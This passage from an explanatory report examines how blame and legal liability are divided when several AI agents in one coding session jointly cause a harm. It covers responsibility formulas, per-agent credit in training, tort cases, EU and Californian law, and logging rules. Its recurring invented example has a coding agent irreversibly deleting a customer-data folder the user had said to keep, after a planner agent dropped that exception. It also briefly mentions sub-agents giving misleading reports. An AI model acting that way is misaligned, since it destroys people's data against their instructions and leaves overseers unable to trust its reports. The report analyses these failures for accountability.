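| One voter in an 11–0 election | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

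Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. The 11 voters' degrees add up to 11/6, so a company could not use them directly to split a bill.

### Agents that act over time with partial information

Agents in a session respond to one another, and each knows only part of what has happened. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts these definitions to such agents. In its model, each agent acts on an "information state", which contains what the agent knows at that moment. For a language-model agent, this would be its context.

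They show why this matters with a story about a bodyguard who can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. He chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

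Triantafyllou and colleagues make two changes. First, a cause and its contingency together may contain nothing superfluous. This rules out the bodyguard's action as a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. Second, an action counts as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined version of events. Suppose the planner would have asked the tester to delete the folder if the coder had refused. Saving the data would then have required both that the coder refuse and that the planner not ask the tester. The simple test would list "the planner didn't ask the tester" as part of the cause of the loss, which is absurd. Under the new definition it is only a contingency, because the coder's refusal would have changed what the planner knew.

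They also close a loophole in the degree of responsibility. Suppose the coder would have repeated the deletion if its first attempt had failed. Two of its actions would then have to change to save the data, so its degree would be 1/2. A coder that would have given up after one attempt would have a degree of 1. The more persistent agent would be less responsible. The new formula leaves out the agent's own actions in the contingency, and averages over all the causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree:

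degree of i = Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) ÷ Σ b_c

Each c pairs a cause with a contingency. For each pairing, m_c is the number of agent i's actions in the cause, k_c is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, excluding i's actions in the contingency, and b_c is the pairing's weight. Both versions of the coder now have a degree of 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this on 250 simulated card games that a two-agent team had failed to win. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 pairings of causes and contingencies. Changing the weights shifted most of the responsibility from one player to the other, so even complete knowledge of a simple game does not produce a single correct division.

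They also assumed that they knew both players' strategies and every random event, and their program searched all the alternatives. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) speeds up the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use. But nobody can write down the equations of a coding agent, so an investigator would have to estimate most of this information from reruns.

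### Per-agent credit in training

In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. A difference reward normally requires another run, or at least a simulation, without the agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which avoids this by training a "critic", a separate network that sees every agent's action and predicts the team's reward. COMA compares an agent's action with the agent's other options while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

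advantage of i = Q(actions taken) − Σ π(a) × Q(same actions, but i does a)

Q is the critic's prediction, and π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. If the critic predicts 0.8 for the chosen action and 0.2 for the only alternative, and the agent chooses each action half the time, the average prediction is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the strategy game StarCraft, COMA trained units faster than other multi-agent methods with critics, and the units performed better. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), COMA was very influential, but few people use it now because newer methods tend to outperform it.

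COMA can average over a game unit's short list of moves, but a language model's action may be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. The simplest alternative is to give every agent the same reward, but *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that a successful run can contain misleading reports from sub-agents and a failed run can contain useful ones. Several recent methods therefore estimate each agent's contribution.

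*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes one of these methods, SHARP, which trains a planner and its workers, all running on Qwen3-8B, to answer questions that need research. Every agent gets a reward when the final answer is correct, a reward for valid tool calls, and an individual credit. The paper presents this credit as a Shapley value but approximates it with leave-one-out, which masks one worker's part of the run and checks whether the answer is still correct. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best multi-agent method without individual credit. The share of harmful sub-agent calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

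Even after training, only 12.96% of sub-agents had positive credit, so more than four in five made no measurable difference. The paper suggests that many were redundant or neutral. Some may have been like B and C in the report example, where masking either one changes nothing because the other found the same fact.

The planner's individual credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. In the invented session, the coder would lose credit for the deletion, but the planner would lose only the shared reward, because its individual credit could not fall below zero however bad its brief was. This is a serious flaw if a company wants planners to learn to write better briefs.

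He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, found a task where Shapley values are cheap to calculate. Agents search software documentation for planted contradictions, and the team submits every contradiction that any member claims to have found. The score of a smaller group is simply the score of its members' combined claims, so no reruns are necessary. They illustrate the credit rules with a team that has four contradictions to find, where a true claim adds 0.25 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.0625:

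| Claims by each agent | Own score | Team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true, one of which the next agent also found | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| The shared true claim and one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

The Shapley value splits credit for the shared discovery and assigns blame for each false claim to the agent that made it. The team reward gives the agent that made three false claims as much as the agent that made two true ones.

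He and colleagues then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in teams of four for 40 steps and tested them on 16 new collections of documentation. This time the score was F1, which combines the share of claims that are true with the share of contradictions found.

| Credit rule in training | Claims that were true | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Own score | 12.2% | 5.5% |
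| Team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Shapley value | 58.4% | 9.2% |

The other two rules made the agents report more claims, most of them false. The Shapley value has a large advantage, but even the best team missed more than 90% of the contradictions. The task also suits the method unusually well because each claim belongs to an identifiable agent. A planner's misleading brief would not appear in the list of claims.

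### The number of groups and the cost of reruns

Most tasks offer no such shortcut, so an exact Shapley value requires a run for every possible group. Each added agent doubles the number of groups, so 20 sub-agents form more than a million. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs, though 100 orders of 20 agents still require about 2,000. With 100 orders, the typical error would be about 0.05 or less if each group always produced the same result.

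Leave-one-out needs only 21 runs for 20 agents, and it often ranks them well enough. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took teams of four to six agents and ran every possible group within each team. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked the agents fairly similarly, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents, and leave-one-out used between about a half and a twelfth as much text. But the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. This matters for coding sessions, where many sub-agents may be interchangeable.

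Lu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its agents, instead of rerunning the task. On a planning task set in Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed.

Reruns also vary by chance. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) presents a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases. In one test, the researchers removed agents that act only after the diagnosis, so the ranking of diseases should not have changed. It did, because the diagnosing agent gave slightly different answers in each run. With 624 patients, a difference of 1 to 2.5 percentage points between two single runs could be chance, and an investigator could easily mistake it for an agent's contribution.

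### What happens when an agent is missing

Removing an agent also changes what the others do, and more reruns cannot solve that problem. Without the planner, the invented session would have had no brief, no coder and no deletion, so leave-one-out would give the planner full blame for the loss even if its brief had been perfect. Some agents can't sensibly be removed at all. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a Thinker to reason about a maths problem and a Solver to answer it. They could remove the Thinker and let the Solver answer alone, but without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

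An agent's share of the credit depends on whether the test removes the agent or replaces its model. Removing an agent shows how much the team depends on having it. In the Minecraft task, Lu and colleagues found that removal concentrated credit on a few agents in teams with a coordinator. Credit was more evenly spread when they instead kept every role and gave one agent a different model, which shows how much depends on the model in that role.

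Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, assign credit by replacing a single message while keeping every agent. Their method, C3, returns to the moment before the message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team continue from each. A team of two agents trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the maths problems in MATH500, compared with 74.5% when both agents received one score for the whole run. Each figure is an average over five training runs, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

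This approach also suits investigations because it resembles rerunning the invented session with a corrected brief. But it becomes less reliable in longer chains if the number of reruns stays the same. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the first message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the choice of first message affected the final result much less in the ten-agent chain, which left little difference to measure.

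C3 also needs a record of everything the agents read, including tool results and stored memory. Real sessions often lack this record. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) also notes that changes to outside systems may be irreversible.

### Causal shares and fault

Even perfectly measured shares can miss differences in fault. In the original invented session, either the planner or the coder could have saved the data by acting differently. Leave-one-out gives each of them 1, the Shapley value gives each 1/2, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The planner still seems more at fault, because it had read the employee's instruction and the coder had not.

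Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the coder's brief gave it reason to expect a 5% chance that the folder contained anything important, its degree of blame would be 0.05, while the planner's would be close to 1. The investigator could instead use what the coder should have known, which would raise the coder's blame if a careful agent would have checked the folder.

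That depends on the coder's duties, which the formulas leave out. In a session with 20 sub-agents, any of them with access to the folder could have copied it first, so each one's failure to do so passes the simple test for a cause. An investigator needs to know whose job it was to make a backup. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal. This helps exclude agents that only behaved normally, but someone still has to decide what counts as normal.

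Chockler and Halpern's definitions also don't account for authority. If the employee had knowingly ordered the deletion of the customer data, the coder would still have caused it, but while following an authorised instruction. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements also require.

The shares also depend on who is counted as a contributor. If the employee's request counts as a third necessary contribution to the loss, the employee, the planner and the coder each have a Shapley value of 1/3. If the planner's work had been divided between two agents, both necessary, each of the four contributors would get 1/4. The coder's share would fall even though the coder did the same thing. This makes the shares a poor basis for deciding who pays, especially when different companies supply the agents and each can choose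 how many to use.

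## Who is liable when several agents contributed to one harm

Even if a formula divides the blame for the deleted folder, someone still has to decide who must compensate the customers. Philosophers and courts dealt with harms caused by several contributors long before AI agents existed, and some of their answers work even when nobody knows who did what.

### Many hands and the nearest human

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to judge each official by whether they helped cause the result and whether they acted willingly and knowingly. He thought the usual answers, blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

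Officials often plead ignorance, but Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that this does not excuse mistakes so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing the particular one. Similarly, the employer in the invented session could not have predicted that the planner would leave out this exception. But incomplete briefs also occurred in the real runs that Li and colleagues studied, so a company that lets agents delete customer data should expect one eventually.

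The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, describes the four levels at which she found it. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, several teams write each program, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead. Sub-agents arguably add a fifth level, because the main agent divides the work again in each session, in ways no engineer chose.

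Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies disclaim liability in their terms. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it has no intentions and cannot be held accountable. The coder is in the same position, even though it performed the deletion.

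When many agents or people may have contributed to a harm, blame can fall on whoever is most visible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who are blamed for an automated system they barely controlled. Unlike the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Early headlines blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information and that the managers had ignored a recurring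 fault in the pipes.

The employee in the invented session could easily become a moral crumple zone. The storage log contains only the employee's name, yet the employee gave the right instruction and may never have seen the planner's brief. A user who had turned off the permission prompts to save time would be harder to excuse, because they would have given up a real chance to stop the deletion.

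### Responsibility without fault

By contrast, Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, spreads responsibility as widely as possible. He considers harms that result from a combination of harmless actions by a network of people, programs or both. By default, he would hold everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, and excuse anyone who could show that they played no part. He compares this to back propagation, the method that adjusts the connections in a neural network after it gives a wrong output. The aim is to make the group do better next time rather than to punish anyone.

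Floridi takes two examples from the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the court held all three cyclists riding abreast entirely responsible, including the two who had been there first, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In 1931, it had considered a river where at most three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily move.

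His rule fits quite well with the collision over test data in the clog-cli run. Each sub-agent's use of the temporary folder would have been harmless without the other's, and nobody would need to establish which went first.

One objection is that the rule is unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts hold people responsible only if they had some control over the outcome and could consider the possible consequences. Floridi replies that some cases are simply tragic, and that in the others people would know the rule beforehand and could take care. He also admits that the rule might make people too cautious.

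A harder objection to answer is that the rule treats contributors alike even when their contributions were very different. A company that built a careful coding agent would be as responsible as one that built a careless planning agent, so it would gain little from its extra care. Thompson had made a similar point against holding only organisations responsible, which leaves all their members equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each did. Floridi can respond that the default is adjustable, as with the boats, but adjusting it requires finding out who could have prevented the harm, which is the question the default was meant to avoid.

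His proposal therefore works better as a way to start an inquiry than as a final verdict. It gives everyone involved a reason to explain their part. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) raises the possibility of giving more weight to the few who had the most control.

Floridi assumes that the members of the network can learn from the outcome and change their behaviour. A coding sub-agent that exists for two minutes can't, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that build, configure and run it.

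Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a milder form of responsibility without fault. He discusses a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, hits and kills a child. It would still be appalling if the driver treated the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an explanation, even if they took every precaution. On this view, the employer owes its customers an account of what happened to their data, though whether it also owes them money is a legal question.

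### Paying for what others did

When an employee carelessly harms someone in the course of their work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it never approved the careless act. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If the planner, the coder and the tester had been three employees, and one of them had carelessly deleted the folder, the customers could have claimed compensation from the employer without knowing which one did it.

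The rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on a wrong committed by a person. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, and courts have generally treated software as its user's tool. Without a contract, the customers would normally have to show that the employer itself was careless, for example because it let agents delete customer data without keeping a backup. This can be harder than showing that an employee was careless, since a careful company's agent can still make a mistake.

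The rules on animals may be a closer model. Floridi notes that the law can hold an animal's keeper strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, regardless of what the animal intended. But legislators or courts would have to extend these rules to software.

Joint and several liability helps victims when more than one party is liable for the same loss. They can claim the whole amount from any of those parties, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others. Suppose customers lose €90,000 and two companies are liable, the first for two thirds and the second for one third. The customers can collect all €90,000 from the second company, which can then claim €60,000 from the first. If the first is bankrupt, the second bears the whole cost. Countries and US states differ on when they apply this rule.

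### Two hunters and one injured eye

Both tools assume that the victim can show who is liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case where the victim couldn't. Summers was hunting quail with two other men, Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up between them and Summers, both men fired in his direction, although they knew where he was. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. Most of the damages were for the eye injury, which only one of the men could have caused. Because both had used the same type of gun and the same size of shot, Summers couldn't show which man it was.

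Ordinarily, Summers would have had to prove which man had hit him, and both could have escaped liability. The court instead required each hunter to prove that he was not the one. Neither did, so each was liable for the whole loss, and the court left them to divide the cost between themselves. The judges reasoned that both men had been negligent and had together put Summers in the unfair position of having to identify which of them had hit him. They added that defendants usually have better access to the evidence.

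Tice also argued that Simonson had told other people the shots were his. The trial court evidently gave this no weight, so an admission didn't settle the matter there either.

Like Summers, customers who lose data in a session cannot see what happened, but the companies that supplied and ran the agents often can. The Supreme Court of California cited an earlier case that is perhaps even closer to the customers' situation, in which a patient injured while unconscious on an operating table could hold anyone connected with the operation liable without identifying who had done what.

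The comparison works best if two suppliers' agents were both careless. For example, the coder and the tester might come from different companies and each delete a folder without checking its contents, when one of the folders held the customer data. If the log didn't show which agent had deleted that folder, a court could reasonably ask each supplier to prove that its agent had not. The agents wouldn't need to have coordinated, because the judges in *Summers* said that the rule also covered people who act independently, although *Orser v. George*, a later California decision, loosely describes it as covering people who act "in unison".

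In the original session, though, the tester was only cleaning up its own temporary files. The court shifted the burden because both hunters had done something wrong, so the decision doesn't support making a supplier pay merely because its agent was active at the time.

The hunters' case doesn't fit the planner and the coder either, because only one hunter's pellet injured the eye, while the planner's brief and the coder's command both contributed to the deletion. If the record is complete, we know what each agent did but not how much each contribution should count. Numerical shares of blame might help with that.

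The comparison also weakens as the number of agents grows. With two equally careless hunters, each has about a one in two chance of having caused the injury. With 20 equally careless sub-agents from 20 companies, each has a one in 20 chance, and holding each company fully liable is much harder to justify. The suppliers also may not have the better evidence. If the transcripts are on the employer's machines, a supplier might need the employer's help to clear itself.

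### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* uses several of these tools in claims over defective products, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older ones. Member states have until 9 December that year to write the new rules into national law. Since coding agents change every few weeks, courts may have to decide when a new version counts as a new product.

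Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, damage to property unless the property was used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The employer and its business customers therefore could not claim for their lost business data. So that the directive can apply, assume that the deleted folder held family photographs that private customers had stored with the company.

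These customers would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the supplier was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how other products that people can be expected to use with it might affect it. It is unclear whether one faulty brief would be enough to prove a defect. People know that language models make mistakes, but it seems reasonable to expect that an agent will not cause a folder to be deleted after its user has said to leave it alone.

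The directive makes this easier to prove. Once the customers have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for a trace with thousands of steps. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

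- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption applies when the case is so technical that the customers face excessive difficulties in proving it, even after disclosure. They then need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court presumes it. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

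Disclosure is less useful if the evidence no longer exists. The customers have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company they can hold liable. The session's transcripts could be gone long before that period ends. A supplier that never had the transcripts cannot disclose them, and any duty to keep logs has to come from other laws. Without the transcripts, the customers would depend mainly on the presumption for technically difficult cases.

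The directive also gives victims several companies to choose from. They can claim from the product's manufacturer and from the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. If they cannot identify any such company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. Like the decision in *Summers*, this puts the burden of identification on someone better placed to meet it.

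Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If someone else, such as the employer, also contributed to the loss, a supplier still cannot pay the customers less. The supplier also cannot limit the customers' claims through its terms of service, which removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability for such claims.

### California's ban on one excuse

California has made a narrower change. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

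The section does not make anyone liable by itself. The customers would still need a ground for their claim, such as the existing duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of "any other person or entity". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

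In the invented session, the planner's supplier could not defend itself by saying that the planner had chosen on its own to omit the exception. It could still argue that the omission was unforeseeable, or that the employer should have kept a backup. Courts may find it hard to separate the unforeseeability argument from the banned one, since saying "we could not have foreseen what our agent did" is quite close to saying "the AI did it". Thompson's point about common mistakes offers a way to separate them, because incomplete briefs in general are foreseeable even though this exact omission may not have been.

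The reference to other persons and entities raises the question of whether the coder's supplier could blame the planner itself. That would let the supplier use the banned excuse in another form. The more sensible reading is that the supplier has to blame a company or a person, such as the planner's supplier or the employer.

The ban also covers the employee, who "used" the system. If customers sued the employee personally, the ban could add to the problem Elish describes, although the employee could still show that the planner had ignored a clear instruction.

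### One supplier or three

In the first case, one supplier made all three agents. The employer's contracts make the employer answerable to its customers, so they can claim from it without mentioning the agents. Private customers in the EU could also claim from the supplier under the directive. They would have to show that the product was defective, but it wouldn't matter whether the defect was in the planner, the coder or the tester.

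The employer would then want its money back. Its contract with the supplier may limit what it can recover, because the directive's ban on such limits protects only the injured person. But the directive allows claims by someone who has taken over an injured person's rights by law or contract. An employer that had compensated its private customers might therefore be able to bring their claims against the supplier.

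The dispute between these two companies would mostly be about whether the product failed or the employer misused it. Which agent did what would matter only if the employer had changed one of them. For example, if the employer had rewritten the coder's standing instructions to skip a check of the folder's contents, it would need to know whether that change contributed to the loss.

If three companies supplied the agents, customers can still claim from the employer as before. They can instead sue a supplier whose product was defective, and that supplier owes them the full amount. The presumptions may spare them from proving exactly what went wrong, but a court would still need some reason to connect the defect to that company's product.

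| Claim | Agents from one supplier | Agents from three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers against the employer, under their contracts | The agent's identity is irrelevant | The agent's identity is irrelevant |
| Private customers against a supplier, under the directive | Irrelevant, because one company made all three | It helps them choose whom to sue, but a liable supplier owes the full amount |
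| Employer against a supplier | Relevant only if the employer changed one of the agents | It largely decides which supplier pays |
| Suppliers against one another | No such claim | It largely decides how they divide the cost |

With a complete record, the planner's supplier would probably bear most of the cost and the tester's supplier none. The coder's supplier might owe a share if a careful coder would have looked inside the folder first. If only the storage log survived, the customers could still get their money from the employer, but the employer would have little evidence to help it recover that money from any of the suppliers.

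Liability also depends on who combined the three agents. If the planner's supplier sold them as one product, the supplier is the manufacturer of the whole and is liable for defective components as well as its own work. If the employer combined them for its own use, it might count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The employer could then be liable to private customers even without a contract.

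A component maker can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the whole product's design or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. The planner's brief would not easily count as such an instruction, because it passed between agents during the session, not between companies. The coder's supplier would do better to argue that the coder was not defective or that the whole system's design was at fault.

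Finally, the company most at fault may not be the one that pays. If the coder's supplier was a small company when it put the coder on the market, the planner's supplier may have agreed in the contract never to recover such losses from it. The directive makes that agreement binding, so the planner's supplier could not recover its losses even by proving that the coder was entirely to blame.

### Does one user's session need new law?

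In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that systems of several agents have outgrown the existing rules. Those rules assume that an identifiable company built the AI and that a person authorised it to act. But when company X's agent hands work to company Y's, which calls company Z's, no human may have chosen that combination. She sees three doctrines under strain:

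- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selects the parts in advance, whereas an agent may select other agents while it works.
- *Respondeat superior* requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, and the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate across companies.
- Joint liability requires evidence of what each company's agent contributed, and most systems do not record enough to provide it.

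Her third argument is the most convincing. With only the storage log, neither a customer nor a court could tell whether the planner's supplier or the coder's should pay. Courts can shift the burden of proof, as in *Summers*, but this works well only when every defendant was at fault.

The other two are weaker. The component rules may be a problem in American law, but the EU directive defines a component as anything integrated into a product or connected with it, including some digital services. The manufacturer need only have authorised or consented to the connection. A company that sells a planner designed to call other companies' agents has arguably consented, even if it never chose a particular one. Under *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for many acts they never specifically authorised, so the greater obstacle to applying it is that an agent is not a person.

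Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence. As the section is worded, all three lose it if they developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The section doesn't specify how they should divide the cost.

She proposes records of every handoff, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give the right result in the invented session, but the wrong one if the employee had mistakenly told the planner that the whole folder was obsolete. To defend itself in that case, the developer would need access to the employee's message.

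For one user's session, there is a good case that the existing liability of the deployer, the company that puts the agents to work, already covers most of what victims need. Customers know who the deployer is. It chose the agents, gave them the token and decided whether to keep a backup. It could also have turned on traces before the session began, so it is partly responsible for the missing records that worry Srinivasan. It owes its customers whatever their contracts promise, and in California it cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defense. Making the deployer pay first may also give it a reason to demand better records from its suppliers, which would probably work better than asking customers to investigate.

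This case is weaker for people who have no contract with the deployer. If the coder had deleted a stranger's files on a shared server, the stranger would usually have to prove that the employer was careless, and might fail if the employer had taken every reasonable precaution. A private user who runs 20 sub-agents at home may also be unable to pay for the damage they do. In the EU, victims could claim against the supplier, but only for private losses caused by a defect. Businesses that were harmed would still depend on contracts, insurance and national law.

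## Government rules on logs, identification and named owners

Compensation law applies after a loss, when it is too late to create missing records of the session. Governments can also require companies to keep records from the start. The European Union has passed such a law, though its logging duties do not apply yet. Singapore has published advice for companies that use agents, the US standards agency NIST is still collecting comments, and an Australian parliamentary committee has made a recommendation.

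### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs must record events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates in use.

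Article 19 requires providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep these logs. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, which use the systems. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

None of these duties apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles. The new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

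Article 12 sets logging rules for whole systems and doesn't mention sessions or individual agents. It requires names only in its additional rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under those rules, the log has to identify the people who verified a match, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, wrongly presents the biometric list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A company that made the same mistake would record more people's names than the Act requires but still wouldn't record the names of any agents.

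The invented session would probably fall outside these duties, because tidying a software project is not a high-risk use. Even if the project were a recruitment program, the high-risk system would be that program, not the coding agent editing it. Suppose instead that the planner, the coder and the tester are parts of a recruitment system and that the missing folder contains job applications. The deletion could lead the system to reject people unfairly, so the Act would probably require the log to include it. But an entry with the time, the system and the folder might be enough, even if it didn't name the coder.

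Article 12 can also be read more strictly, because it requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". If a system divides its work among several agents, a provider can hardly monitor it properly with a log that doesn't distinguish them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a related argument about people who work with AI. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the Act in high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and the division of roles. The planner's faulty brief was a breakdown in delegation, so a log that met this standard would probably contain it. However, this is the paper's interpretation, and regulators and courts may require less.

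The six-month retention period is much longer than the 30 days for which Claude Code keeps transcripts by default, but much shorter than the three years that private customers in the EU have to sue over a defective product. The requirement covers only logs under a company's control, so a supplier has nothing to keep if the transcripts exist only on the employer's machines.

The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the employer in the recruitment example would have to choose a responsible person but could still have a log that doesn't identify the coder.

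### Singapore's advice on agent identities

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is much more specific about agents. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an update in May. The framework is not binding. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide.

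Singapore's framework recommends that each agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. In the invented session, the coder's identity would be tied to the planner's, and the planner's to the employee's. If the storage service recorded the coder's identity, or the employer could match its own records to the service's log, an investigator would know which agent deleted the folder and which agent supervised that agent.

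But "unique" leaves some room for interpretation. A company might give its coding product a single identity, shared by the planner, the coder and the tester, and consider the advice followed. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending an identifier for each running copy. The company would still need to keep the messages between its agents, because an identity doesn't preserve the brief.

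Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) notes that the framework also covers human accountability, and that organisations should give users a contact for reporting a malfunctioning agent. This would help the employee get the coder stopped quickly if someone could tell which agent to stop.

### NIST's unfinished project

NIST has asked many of the right questions but has not yet answered them. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), describes a possible project that would link an agent's actions to the agent's own identity in the logs, and link the agent to a specific user so that someone remains accountable. A log with both links would distinguish the agent that acted from the person accountable for it, which an employee's name alone cannot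 do.

Whether the log would name the coder depends on what counts as an agent. Booth and colleagues ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for one task. If the whole coding agent had one fixed identity, the log would not distinguish the coder from the tester. They also ask how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to link an action to a person's authorisation. They suggest software development as one test case, so the project could eventually deal with a session much like the invented one.

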